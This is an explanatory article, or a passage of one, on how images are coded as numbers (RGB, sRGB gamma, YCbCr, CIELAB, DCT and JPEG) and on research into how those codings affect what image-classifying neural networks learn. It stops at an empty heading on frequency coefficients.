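# Image codings preferred by neural networks and by people

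## How images are written as numbers, and what it means for a network to prefer a coding

A digital image is a grid of numbers in which each cell, or pixel, is a small patch of a single colour. A rule called a coding sets which numbers stand for which colour. Engineers designed the usual codings around human eyes, so they record differences that people notice in more detail than differences that people miss. Artificial neural networks that label pictures mostly receive images in these same codings, largely for practical reasons. Most pictures are stored in compressed files, usually JPEG. *Less is More* (dos Santos and Almeida, 2021) describes the ordinary routine, in which software decodes the file into red, green and blue values and passes those to the network.

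An *input coding* is the rule that turns an image into the numbers a network receives. Examples include red, green and blue values, and the frequency coefficients in a JPEG file. A coding that suits a human viewer may not suit a network, and researchers have tried many alternatives.

### RGB values and gamma encoding

The RGB coding gives each pixel three numbers, for red, green and blue. With eight bits per number, each runs from 0 to 255. A colour image 224 pixels square is an array of 224 × 224 × 3, or 150,528, numbers. Three numbers per pixel are enough because the human retina has three kinds of colour-sensitive cone cell, and two lights look the same if they excite each kind by the same amount, even if their spectra differ.

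The order of the three colour values is a convention. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, warns programmers that OpenCV, a widely used image library, loads photographs with blue first, while most other Python tools expect red first. Mixing up the two orders gives a picture the wrong colours, although every number is unchanged.

A camera sensor measures *linear light*, meaning that twice the light gives twice the reading. RGB files usually do not store linear light, because human vision responds to ratios of light and hardly at all to absolute differences. *The rehabilitation of gamma* (Poynton, 1998) puts the smallest visible step at about one percent of luminance, which is light intensity weighted by the eye's sensitivity to each wavelength. A surface with 18 percent of the luminance of white looks about half as bright as white.

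If a file stored linear light in eight bits, the step from code 100 to code 101 would be one percent, which is just at the threshold of visibility. The step from 25 to 26 would be four percent, and a smooth shadow would break up into visible bands. The step from 200 to 201 would be half a percent, which nobody can see. Poynton calculates that linear coding needs about 9,900 codes, or 14 bits, to cover a hundredfold range of luminance without visible steps. If each code stands for one percent more light than the last, about 463 codes are enough, since 1.01 multiplied by itself 463 times is roughly 100. That is about nine bits, and eight are good enough for broadcast television, which has a narrower range.

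*Gamma encoding* comes close to this spacing. It raises the linear value to a power smaller than one before rounding, which gives more codes to dark values and fewer to bright ones. The version in general use is sRGB, the default on the web, which Stokes, Anderson and colleagues (1996) proposed in *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet*. They noted that linear coding would put a middle grey at code 46, leaving few codes for everything darker. The sRGB curve puts the same grey at about 118.

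W3C's *CSS Color Module Level 4* (2022) gives the formula for decoding sRGB. Inverted, it reads as follows for a linear value L between about 0.003 and 1:

encoded value = 1.055 × L^(1/2.4) − 0.055

Below 0.003 the curve is a straight line, 12.92 × L. Multiplying by 255 and rounding gives the stored code. Here is one dark brown pixel, on a scale where 1 is the brightest value the screen can show:

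| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear light | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Eight-bit code without gamma encoding | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| After the sRGB curve | 0.152 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| Eight-bit sRGB code | 39 | 25 | 16 |

Decoding the codes 5, 3 and 1 gives a green that is 18 percent too strong and a blue that is 22 percent too weak. Decoding 39, 25 and 16 gives values within 4 percent of the original light in every channel.

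### Separating brightness from colour

People see fine detail in brightness much better than fine detail in colour. RGB cannot exploit this, because each of its three numbers mixes the two. The YCbCr coding pulls them apart. Y, the luma, is a weighted sum that stands for brightness; Cb says how far the pixel leans towards blue, and Cr how far it leans towards red. Ecma International's *JPEG File Interchange Format (JFIF)* (2009) gives the conversion from eight-bit RGB, which amounts to this:

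Y = 0.587 G + 0.299 R + 0.114 B

Cb = 128 + (B − Y) / 1.772

Cr = 128 + (R − Y) / 1.402

A grey pixel has 128 for both Cb and Cr. The brown pixel, with RGB codes 39, 25 and 16, becomes Y = 28, Cb = 121 and Cr = 136, so it is dark, with slightly less blue and slightly more red than a grey pixel of the same luma. Poynton points out that luma only approximates luminance, because it is a sum of gamma-encoded values and true luminance is calculated from linear ones.

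CIELAB, often written L\*a\*b\*, has a more ambitious aim. The International Commission on Illumination designed it in 1976 so that equal numerical steps would look like roughly equal changes of colour. L\* is lightness from 0 to 100, a\* runs from green to red, and b\* from blue to yellow, the opposed pairs in which people experience hue. To reach it from RGB, W3C prescribes undoing the gamma encoding, mixing the linear values into a device-independent coding called XYZ, adjusting for the reference white, and only then applying the CIELAB formula. For lightness that formula is, except very near black,

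L\* = 116 × (Y/Yn)^(1/3) − 16

where Y is now true luminance and Yn the luminance of white. The brown pixel has about 1.2 percent of white's luminance and a lightness of about 10. A violet with RGB codes 118, 84 and 205 has L\* = 44.36, a\* = 36.05 and b\* = −58.99, so it lies towards red on one axis and well towards blue on the other. The match with perceived difference is only approximate, but it is much closer than in RGB.

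### Spatial frequency and JPEG

The codings so far treat each pixel alone. Others describe how pixels vary across the image. *Spatial frequency* is the rate of that variation: a clear sky is nearly all low frequency, and fur or gravel has a lot of high frequency. The *discrete cosine transform* (DCT) rewrites a block of pixels as a sum of cosine patterns, from a flat one to a fine checkerboard. For an 8 × 8 block with pixel values f(x, y), the coefficient for horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

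F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ f(x, y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

The sum runs over all 64 pixels, and C is 1/√2 at frequency zero and 1 elsewhere. The transform turns 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients. Each coefficient is the strength of one pattern, and adding up the patterns at those strengths restores the block.

JPEG, a compression standard from 1992, combines the DCT with the brightness–colour split. In dos Santos and Almeida's description, the encoder converts RGB to YCbCr and halves the resolution of Cb and Cr in both directions, because eyes are less sensitive to colour detail than to brightness detail. This reduces the numbers needed for four neighbouring pixels from twelve to six. The encoder then cuts each component into 8 × 8 blocks, subtracts 128 from every value and applies the DCT. If every pixel in a block has the brown pixel's luma of 28, the subtraction gives a block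 of −100s, and the DCT gives only one non-zero coefficient, −800, for the flat pattern.

Most of the saving in file size begins with the next step, quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step of 16, a coefficient of 30 becomes 2, and the decoder restores it as 32. With a step of 100, it becomes 0 and that pattern vanishes from the block. JPEG tables generally use larger steps for higher frequencies, since people are poor at judging the exact strength of fine variation. The example tables in ISO/IEC's *Examples and guidelines* (1993), an annex to the standard, are based on "psychovisual thresholding", or measurements of how small a change people can detect. *DeepN-JPEG* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) redesigned such tables for networks. Finally, the encoder compresses the rounded numbers without further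 loss.

### The image classifier

An *image classifier* takes the coded image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels. The classifiers here are neural networks, which perform a long series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers and have millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A program trains the network by *gradient descent*. It measures how wrong the network's scores are on some labelled images, calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, moves them all slightly, and repeats.

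Most of the networks contain *convolution* layers, which slide a small grid of weights across the image and record at each position how strongly the local pattern matches the grid. *Pooling* layers shrink the resulting maps by keeping the maximum or the average of each small neighbourhood. The final layers turn the result into a score for each label. A common training set is ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories and another 50,000 for testing. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of test images for which the correct label gets the highest score. A *frozen classifier* is a trained network whose parameters the experimenter holds fixed while changing its input.

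### Three meanings of "prefer"

When researchers say that a network "prefers" a coding, they are describing a measured outcome, not a taste. They use the word, or similar ones, for at least three different outcomes.

One test of whether a network prefers a coding uses a frozen classifier. The experimenter recodes the test images and compares the network's top-1 accuracy before and after. This takes little compute, but training fitted the network's parameters to one coding, so almost any other starts at a disadvantage. If accuracy rises anyway, the recoded images suit this particular network better than its usual input does, but a drop may only reflect that the network wasn't trained on the new coding.

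A different experiment is to train a new network from scratch on each coding and compare the trained networks. A difference that is stable across repeated runs is evidence of how easily this kind of network learns from each coding. Keeping the comparison fair is difficult. An image of 224 × 224 × 3 RGB values becomes, as DCT coefficients at full colour resolution, an array of 28 × 28 positions with 192 coefficients each. Both arrays contain 150,528 numbers, but a network built for the first shape cannot take the second without changes to its early layers. The experimenter has then changed both the coding and the network, and has to find out which change caused the difference in results.

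In the last meaning, the preferred coding is the one an optimiser arrives at. The experimenter gives the coding adjustable parameters, such as the exponent of the gamma curve, and uses gradient descent to tune them to reduce the classifier's error, rather than comparing a few codings fixed in advance. The classifier can stay frozen, which fits the coding to one trained network, or it can learn alongside the coding. Either way, the result depends on the starting values and on the family of codings allowed. A parameter can also change a lot while accuracy barely changes, so a large change alone is weak evidence of a benefit.

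In the example of the swapped colour channels, whether networks prefer red-first images depends on which meaning of "prefer" is used. A frozen classifier trained on red-first images will apply its weights for red to the blue values if it is given blue-first images, and its accuracy can fall. A network trained from scratch on blue-first images should do as well as one trained on red-first images, because an ordinary network starts from random weights drawn the same way for every channel. An optimiser that could reorder the channels would tend to restore the red-first order for the frozen classifier, but would not tend towards either order for an untrained network.

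### Lossless and lossy recoding

ITU's *Information Technology* (1992), the text of the JPEG standard, calls a process lossless when the decoder's output is identical to the encoder's input. Swapping channels is a *lossless recoding* in this sense, and so is the DCT when the arithmetic is precise enough. Dos Santos and Almeida note that JPEG loses information only through reduced colour resolution and quantisation. These two steps make it a *lossy recoding*.

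A lossless recoding keeps all the information that could identify the object, so missing information cannot explain a change in accuracy. The likely cause is a mismatch with the training data if the classifier is frozen, or the network's *inductive bias* if it is trained from scratch. Inductive bias is a network's tendency, present before training, to settle on some solutions rather than others.

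A lossy recoding discards information, and the change in accuracy helps show whether the network needed it. A fall suggests that it did, though compression also adds artifacts, such as visible block edges, that could be the cause instead. Unchanged accuracy suggests that the lost detail was irrelevant or that the same evidence survives elsewhere in the image. A rise would mean that the discarded information had been hindering the network, since a fixed rule for discarding information cannot add evidence about the label.

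In practice, whether a recoding is lossless depends on rounding. Undoing gamma encoding is lossless if the program keeps enough decimal places. If it rounds the linear values back to eight bits, sRGB codes 0 to 6, the darkest shades, all become 0. Rounding also causes errors in the conversion to YCbCr. The brown pixel comes back unchanged, but a pixel with red 0, green 0 and blue 1 comes back with blue at 0 or 2, depending on how the software rounds a half. These errors are small, but an experiment must avoid them to call its recoding lossless.

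### The coding and the representation

The input coding is also different from the *internal representation*, the set of numbers the network computes from its input at each layer. Liu and colleagues call the outputs of convolution layers "feature maps". People choose the coding in advance and apply the same rule to every image. The representation differs from layer to layer, and it changes during training because it depends on the network's parameters.

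Networks with different input codings may arrive at similar internal representations, and networks with the same coding may arrive at different ones. Apart from rounding, converting RGB to YCbCr takes only three weighted sums with constants added, which a convolution layer can compute exactly. A network that receives RGB can therefore separate brightness from colour in its first layer, and a network that receives YCbCr can mix them again. A preference for a coding, in any of the three senses, is at best indirect evidence about what happens deeper in the network.

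The same caution applies to pictures of a coding. A screen treats any three numbers it receives as sRGB values. If it receives the brown pixel's YCbCr values, 28, 121 and 136, it shows a dull teal. The teal appears because the screen reads YCbCr values as sRGB, whether or not a network has processed the image.

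## Theory: why a coding that loses no information can still change what a network learns

Every lossless recoding has an inverse. A large enough network could compute that inverse, at least approximately, in its first layers and then process the image as if it had not been recoded. But training does not always lead to such a network, because gradient descent reaches only some of the solutions that a network could represent. The choice among lossless codings therefore often affects accuracy.

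*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) examines the same gap between two kinds of network. In a *fully connected* layer, every unit takes a weighted sum of all the input values, with a separate weight for each, whereas a convolution layer reuses one small grid of weights. A wide enough fully connected network can compute the same function as any convolutional one if some of its weights are zero and others are equal. Yet convolutional networks usually classify images much better after training on the same number of examples. Li and colleagues therefore look for the explanation in the combination of architecture and training algorithm, and an explanation of coding effects has to start with that combination too.

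### Shuffled pixels

The simplest case is a fixed shuffle. A program picks one random order for the pixels and applies it to every image in training and testing. The shuffle is lossless, because reversing it restores the picture, but to a person the result looks like television static.

A fully connected network learns equally well from the shuffled images. For example, if an image has two pixels with values 3 and 1, a unit with weights 0.2 and 0.5 outputs 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1. If the correct output is 2, gradient descent increases each weight by the product of the learning rate, the shortfall of 0.9 and the pixel value. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.47 and 0.59, and the output becomes 2. Swapping the two pixels and the two starting weights also swaps the updated weights, to 0.59 and 0.47, and the output is again 2.

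In a real experiment, nobody needs to swap the starting weights to match the pixels, because the program draws all the weights at random from one distribution. Starting weights of 0.5 and 0.2 are exactly as likely as 0.2 and 0.5. Single runs differ by chance, but the expected accuracy is the same.

The argument fails for a convolutional network because its small grids of weights combine neighbouring pixels, and after the shuffle those neighbours come from unrelated parts of the picture. Rearranging the weights inside a 3 × 3 grid cannot make it cover a former neighbour that is now a hundred positions away.

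Li and colleagues prove that a learner that exploits adjacency can need far fewer examples than one that doesn't. The task is to tell whether two white pixels in an otherwise black strip of d pixels are next to each other or separated by one black pixel. A small convolutional network that fits its training examples has a 99 percent chance of solving the task perfectly after about nine examples. Any learner that is unaffected by shuffling the pixels needs at least d/10 examples to bring its expected error down to a quarter, which is 1,000 examples for a strip of 10,000 pixels. The theorem compares two learners on one coding, but it suggests why a convolutional network does worse on shuffled images, since shuffling removes the adjacency that gave it the advantage.

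### How far the symmetry reaches

The argument covers more than shuffles. If each image is a point with one coordinate per number, a shuffle is a special case of an *orthogonal transformation*, a rotation or reflection that leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. Li and colleagues show this for linear regression, where gradient descent updates the weights w by

w(t+1) = w(t) − η X (Xᵀ w(t) − y)

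X holds the training images as columns, y holds the correct outputs, and η is the learning rate. Suppose a recoding U replaces X with UX, and the weights start at U w(0) instead of w(0). The outputs Xᵀ Uᵀ U w(0) are unchanged because UᵀU is the identity. The first update is therefore the original one multiplied by U, and so is every later update. In a deep network the same reasoning applies to each unit of the first layer, so the later layers receive what they would have received without the recoding. Li and colleagues credit the idea to Andrew Ng, who used it in 2004 to compare ways of penalising large weights in simpler learners.

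The guarantee depends on how the experimenter trains the network. For fully connected networks, Li and colleagues list these examples:

| Recoding that makes no difference | Training algorithm | Starting weights, first layer | Penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sign of some inputs | Adam, AdaGrad | Any symmetric distribution | Any ℓp norm |
| Shuffling the inputs | Adam, AdaGrad | Independent draws from one distribution | Any ℓp norm |
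| Any rotation or reflection | Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Independent Gaussian draws | ℓ2 norm (sum of squares) |
| Any invertible linear map | Newton's method | All zero | None |

Adam and AdaGrad, two common variants of gradient descent, adjust the step size separately for each weight. A shuffle only changes which weight gets which step size, but a rotation mixes the weights together, so the separate adjustments no longer correspond to the original ones.

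The 8 × 8 DCT, as scaled in JPEG, is a rotation. According to the table, a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights, trained by plain gradient descent, should therefore learn equally well from pixels and from DCT coefficients, but this is not guaranteed with Adam. The conversion from RGB to YCbCr is not a rotation, because it shrinks some colour differences more than others. Gamma encoding is not linear, so no row of the table covers it.

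Indifference to the coding increases the amount of data a learner needs, because a learner that does equally well on every rotation of a task must in effect be able to learn all of those rotations. Li and colleagues construct a task in which the learner must decide which half of the inputs has the larger sum of squares. On this task, any rotation-indifferent learner needs a number of examples that grows with d², while a convolutional network needs a number that does not grow with d. The researchers also tried a version on 32 × 32 colour images, labelled by whether the first colour channel had a larger sum of squares than the second. Convolutional networks consistently beat fully connected ones, on both random noise and photographs.

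### Scaling and whitening

A recoding that stretches some directions more than others changes what even a fully connected network learns, because it changes the *curvature* of the error, which is how sharply the slope changes as a weight moves. For a single weighted sum with squared error, the curvature in any direction is proportional to the average squared size of the data in that direction. Gradient descent must keep its steps small enough for the most curved direction, so it progresses slowly in the flat ones.

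Ordinary pixels give very uneven curvature because neighbours usually have similar values. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.98. The variance is 1.98 along the direction in which both brighten together, and 0.02 along the direction in which one brightens as the other darkens. Gradient descent learns the first about 99 times faster. In 1998, Yann LeCun and colleagues gave what is now the standard advice, which is to subtract the mean from each input, give the inputs similar variances and, if possible, remove the correlations between them. *Whitening* does all of this by rotating the data into uncorrelated directions and dividing each by its standard deviation, so that every direction has variance 1. It is lossless if no direction starts with zero variance.

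Wadia and Duckworth (2020) found in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* that whitening can nevertheless make a network less accurate on new images. They prove that a network with a fully connected first layer can generalise only from the inner products between images, which measure how strongly each pair of images overlaps. This follows from the symmetry argument, because a rotation changes everything about the images except their inner products, and rotating the images does not affect what such a network learns.

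Whitening removes information from that table. In the extreme case, there are fewer images than numbers per image, and the program computes the whitening from training and test images together. Every image then has the same length and, apart from a small effect of subtracting the mean, is at right angles to every other. The table no longer shows that one cat resembles another cat more than a truck. With more images, the loss is only partial. The recoding is lossless in the ordinary sense, because anyone who kept the whitening matrix could recover the original pictures, but the training procedure cannot use the information preserved this way.

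Newton's method, which corrects its steps for curvature, has the same problem even when the data are not recoded. It gives the same predictions on raw and whitened data (last row of the table), so it must do as badly on raw data as on whitened data. Wadia and Duckworth's experiments confirmed the harm on several architectures, including in cases that did not meet the theorem's conditions. In these experiments, second-order methods with regularisation, which correct only partly for curvature, offered a compromise. They trained faster, lost less information and sometimes generalised better. Faster training on a coding is therefore weak evidence that the final network will be more accurate.

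### One informative direction at a time

Convolutional networks lack the rotation symmetry, so the question for them is which directions they learn easily. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, measured this with artificial images of the form

x = εyv + w

Here y is the label, either +1 or −1. The pattern v has length 1 and is the same in every image of a dataset, ε is its strength, and w is random noise with no component along v. Each image is a 32 × 32 greyscale grid of 1,024 numbers. Multiplying an image by v, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products gives exactly ε or −ε, depending on the label, so one weighted sum can classify every image correctly. But the pattern is hard to find because the noise is much larger. In the main experiment, ε was 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 3 in every direction perpendicular to v and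 a typical total length of 96.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues made one dataset for each pattern in the Fourier basis, a set of waves much like the cosine patterns of the DCT, and trained a new network on each dataset's 10,000 training images. The datasets differ only by a rotation, so a learner without directional bias should do equally well on all of them. For each architecture, they mapped the test accuracy for each wave, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

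Logistic regression, a single weighted sum followed by a yes-or-no decision, scored close to 100 percent across the whole map. The convolutional networks did well only in parts of it, which differed between architectures. DenseNet, a very large network, generalised for only a few waves. All the convolutional networks except LeNet, a small early design, still reached nearly 100 percent on their training images by fitting the noise in those images instead of finding the pattern.

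Too much capacity is a poor explanation for the networks' uneven accuracy across frequencies. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers and enlarged the final layer to fit, the networks had more parameters, but their accuracy improved and became roughly even.

### What pooling does to a pattern

Pooling can remove the information altogether. Patterns that differ before average pooling can look the same after it, which is called *aliasing*. If a long strip of pixels is pooled in pairs, a wave that repeats every six pixels and one that repeats every three both become waves that repeat every three values. If the label depends on the first wave, noise from the second now obscures it.

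Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues derive the best accuracy that any classifier can reach after such a layer. For pooling in pairs, their formula reduces to

best accuracy = 1 − Q(εm / σm′)

where m is the share of the informative wave that survives the averaging, m′ is the share of the interfering wave that survives, and Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal random number exceeds t. With ε = 1 and σ = 3, four patterns give these results:

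| Informative pattern | Interfering pattern | m | m′ | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Repeats every 2 pixels | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Repeats every 6 pixels | Repeats every 3 pixels | 0.87 | 0.50 | 72% |
| Repeats every 3 pixels | Repeats every 6 pixels | 0.50 | 0.87 | 58% |
| Repeats every 2 pixels | Flat | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The last pattern alternates between light and dark, so each pair averages to zero and any classifier is left guessing.

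Real networks have convolution layers before the pooling, and these can filter out the interfering wave in advance. The second effect of pooling remains even then. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues analyse a simplified linear network with adjustable filters in front of a pooling layer. As long as m is not zero, the filters can amplify the informative wave by 1/m, suppress everything else and reach the same best accuracy for every wave. Gradient descent finds some of these solutions much more slowly than others. The speed depends on the ratio

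ζ = ε²m² / (σ² × the largest m² of any wave)

which compares the curvature due to the pattern with the largest curvature due to noise. For ε = 1 and σ = 0.5, ζ is 4 for a wave that passes through the averaging at full strength and 1 for a wave that loses half its strength. Near or below 1, large oscillations caused by the noise hold up learning. The full networks behaved in a similar way. Even with little noise, they needed many more training steps for some waves than for others.

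### Finding the directions without training

Fourier waves were a convenient first guess, but a network's easiest directions need not be pure waves. Testing random patterns does not reveal these directions, because each pattern mixes easy and hard ones, and accuracy is nearly the same for all the patterns. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues instead estimate the directions from untrained networks. They draw random starting weights and measure how the output responds to a change in each of the 1,024 pixels. The list of these responses is the *input gradient*. They repeat this for many random draws, then use principal component analysis to find the direction in which the gradients vary most, the next one at right angles to it, and so on. They call the ordered list the *neural anisotropy directions* of the architecture.

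The justification is a bound on how many random networks respond to a pattern v:

P((vᵀ∇f)² ≥ η) ≤ vᵀCv / η

where ∇f is the input gradient, C is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over random weights, and η is any chosen threshold. If vᵀCv is small, few starting networks respond to v, and solutions that use v are rare. This makes it plausible that v is hard to learn but does not prove it. The evidence is experimental. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built new datasets with these directions as v, the accuracy of convolutional networks fell steadily from the first direction to the last. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) states the result as a rule: accuracy on such a dataset rises with the alignment between v and the leading directions of C.

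For logistic regression and for a network with one fully connected hidden layer, C is a multiple of the identity matrix, so all directions rank equally. This agrees with the symmetry argument. A fully connected network with three hidden layers of 500 units also generalised perfectly in every direction tested. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which do best on photographs, had the strongest bias. The bias did not always depend on frequency, and the leading directions of ResNet-18 combine many separate frequencies. Despite this bias, ResNet-18 learned the pattern in every direction when given enough training images.

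These datasets are very artificial, with two classes, no wrong labels and a straight boundary. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) instead used a task in which the two classes form concentric circles in a plane and all other directions contain noise. Fully connected networks learned the circles in any plane, but ResNet-18 seldom generalised when the plane was chosen at random. It succeeded when both axes of the plane lay along directions to which untrained networks respond strongly, but failed when only one did.

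Movahedi and colleagues also suggest why a measurement on untrained networks predicts the result of training. In the simple networks they analyse, the first changes to C follow the variation in the training data only in directions where C is already large. They hypothesise that this continues throughout training. If so, a direction that has almost no effect on the output at the start would still have almost none after training, even if it contained the label.

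### Flipping CIFAR-10

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then turned to real photographs. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten categories, such as cats, trucks and ships. They recoded every image x, in training and test sets alike, as

x′ = U flip(Uᵀx)

The columns of U are the neural anisotropy directions. Uᵀx describes the image as a list of strengths, one for each direction. The flip reverses this list, so the first and last directions swap strengths, as do the second and second-to-last, and so on. Multiplying by U turns the new list back into pixels. The recoding preserves distances between images, and applying it again restores the original, so it is lossless if the program keeps the fractional and negative values it produces.

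Several convolutional networks trained with the same settings on both versions of the images reached close to zero training error in both cases, but their test accuracy was significantly lower on the flipped images. What the networks learned from the flipped images fit the training set but generalized less well to new images.

In another experiment that supports this account, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues added a small artificial signal that revealed the label to the CIFAR-10 training images, and left the test images unchanged. A ResNet-18 relied on the signal and did very badly on the test images when the signal lay along the first directions, but it learned from the photographs and generalised almost perfectly when the signal lay along the last ones.

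The size of the penalty depends on the recoding and on the task. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) swapped low frequencies with high ones by flipping images in the DCT of the whole image instead of along the anisotropy directions. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached a top-1 accuracy of 76.15 percent with ordinary images and 68.12 percent with flipped ones. On MNIST (handwritten digits), LeNet scored 99.35 percent with ordinary images and 99.34 percent with flipped ones. Networks trained on flipped CIFAR-10 still reached 87.42 percent (VGG-19), 88.67 percent (ResNet-18) and 91.19 percent (DenseNet-121).

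These networks had partly adapted to the new coding. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) describes how the same group measured the smallest change in each frequency band that altered a network's answer. For ordinary ImageNet and MNIST images, small changes at low frequencies were enough, while high frequencies required much larger ones. After training on flipped images, the pattern roughly reversed. The networks had become more sensitive to the frequencies that now held the useful information, but on ImageNet they still lost eight points of accuracy.

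Both flips show that a lossless recoding can make learning harder. They do not show that ordinary pixels are the best coding. The flip by anisotropy directions is designed to be close to a worst case, and another rotation might do better than pixels. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that researchers have gradually settled on architectures whose biases suit the standard image sets. If so, convolutional networks do well on pixel grids partly because researchers selected architectures that do.

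The results may not carry over to *vision transformers*, which cut an image into square patches and pass the values of each patch through the same fully connected layer. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues left transformers to later work. The symmetry argument implies that rearranging the pixels inside every patch in the same way should make no difference to a transformer with independent random starting weights, even if it trains with Adam. The argument does not cover shuffles that move pixels between patches.

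It is also unclear how closely a network's easy directions match what people see well. LTS4's *neural anisotropy directions*, a web article from the group's laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL, reports that for most convolutional networks these directions lie mainly at low spatial frequencies. Natural images have most of their content there, and human vision is most sensitive to it. The group did not test people on the flipped images or the artificial patterns, so the overlap is a conjecture. The fully connected network learns as well from static as from a photograph, so the match does not hold for every network.

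## Networks trained from scratch on different codings

The flipped CIFAR-10 images came from a recoding designed to be hard to learn. Engineers designed YCbCr for television, CIELAB for colour matching and the DCT for compression, and these origins don't indicate whether a network learns from the codings more or less easily than from RGB. Experimenters test this by training a new network on each coding with the same images, labels, architecture and training settings.

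Even this design favours RGB somewhat, because researchers chose the usual learning rates, starting weights and layer sizes by trying them on RGB images. Accuracy also varies slightly by chance, because each run starts from different random weights and the test images are only a sample. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy of about 79 percent has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points from the sampling of images alone. A gap between two codings is informative only if it is clearly larger than this chance variation.

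### Colour codings for objects

Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, compared colour codings as part of a long series of tests that each changed one design choice. They used CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, on images of 128 × 128 pixels, so a training run took about a day. The network reached a top-1 accuracy of 47.1 percent with RGB input. They trained further copies on YCbCr, CIELAB, greyscale and HSV. HSV describes a pixel by its hue (an angle on the colour wheel), its saturation (how far it is from grey) and its value (the largest of its three RGB numbers). The brown pixel with codes 39, 25 and 16 has a hue of 23 degrees, a saturation of 59 percent and a value of 39.

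RGB gave the best result. Greyscale scored 5.8 points lower with the standard conversion formula and 5.2 points lower with a learned one. Greyscale discards colour information, so this drop suggests that CaffeNet used colour for a modest share of its correct answers. The other conversions also did worse than RGB, although they are lossless apart from rounding. The error of the network trained on CIELAB had not improved after 10,000 training steps.

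That failure was probably a problem of training and not of CIELAB as such, because another team got its best result from the same coding. Gowda and Yuan (2019), in *ColorNet*, trained a small network with four convolution layers on CIFAR-10 in ten codings:

| Coding | What the numbers stand for | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIELAB | Lightness, green–red, blue–yellow | 80.43% |
| HED | Amounts of three microscope stains | 78.98% |
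| RGB | Red, green, blue | 78.89% |
| YUV | Brightness and two colour differences | 78.89% |
| LCH | CIELAB with colour as strength and hue angle | 78.82% |
| YCbCr | Brightness and two colour differences | 78.81% |
| YIQ | Brightness and two colour differences | 78.79% |
| YPbPr | Brightness and two colour differences | 78.78% |
| XYZ | Device-independent mixtures of linear light | 78.72% |
| HSV | Hue, saturation, value | 78.57% |

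Nine of the ten accuracies lie within 0.41 points of each other, which is 41 images out of 10,000 and about one standard error. CIELAB is 1.54 points above RGB, a gap that the choice of test images alone does not easily explain. But Gowda and Yuan report a single accuracy for each coding, with no spread over repeated runs, and the highest of ten noisy figures is probably partly due to luck. The LCH result also makes it harder to credit CIELAB's design, because LCH has the same lightness channel and describes the same colours, yet its network did no better than the one trained on RGB. CIELAB numbers also cover a different range from RGB numbers, and unless the program rescales them, that difference alone can affect training.

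Gowda and Yuan concluded that single conversions give "more or less the same results" and focused on combining them. Averaging the outputs of five networks, each trained on a different coding, raised accuracy to 83.61 percent. They infer from this that different codings suit different categories. However, they had no control in which all the networks received RGB, and averaging several networks usually helps even then. Feeding all five codings into one network gave 81.63 percent, so much of the gain came from having several networks.

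### Faces in HSV and in grey

In *What's color got to do with it?*, Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023) measured the variation between runs. They trained face-recognition networks on 3.9 million colour photographs of about 205,000 people. They trained each network five times independently in RGB, and compared these runs with one in HSV and one in greyscale. The greyscale images had three equal channels, so the architecture could stay the same. They tested all the networks in the greyscale comparison on colour photographs, including those trained only on greyscale. The table gives average accuracy over five standard benchmarks for ArcFace, one of the two training objectives. The number in each network's name is its number of layers.

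| Network | RGB, mean of five runs ± standard deviation | HSV | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.38 ± 0.07 | 96.13 | 96.13 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.28 ± 0.08 | 97.34 | 97.19 |
| ResNet-101 | 97.45 ± 0.11 | 97.47 | 97.48 |

Only the shallowest network did clearly worse in HSV. Bhatta and colleagues' significance test is lenient because it treats the single HSV figure as exact. If HSV runs vary as much as RGB runs do, the 0.25-point deficit in the table is still distinguishable from run-to-run variation, but the 0.12-point deficit for ResNet-18 with the other objective, AdaFace, is not, although they count it as significant.

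Bhatta and colleagues suggest that a shallow network lacks the capacity to handle the relationships between hue, saturation and value. Hue is an awkward input because it is an angle. 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same red but lie at opposite ends of the numerical scale, so a weighted sum treats them as very different. ResNet-50 made little use of hue after training on HSV. Its first-layer weights were close to zero for hue and varied most for value, which is roughly a greyscale picture.

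The networks trained on RGB also made little use of colour. Most of their active first-layer filters had similar weights for red, green and blue. When Bhatta and colleagues cut the first layer of ResNet-50 from 64 filters to one, that filter learned to convert the photograph to greyscale, and average accuracy was 97.25 percent, well within the range of the ordinary runs. A person's skin colour varies a great deal between web photographs, so it is a poor clue to identity. A task that needs so little colour is a poor test of which colour coding is best, and the small gaps found with HSV should not be assumed to hold for object recognition, where Mishkin and colleagues found that colour mattered more.

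### Frequency coefficients

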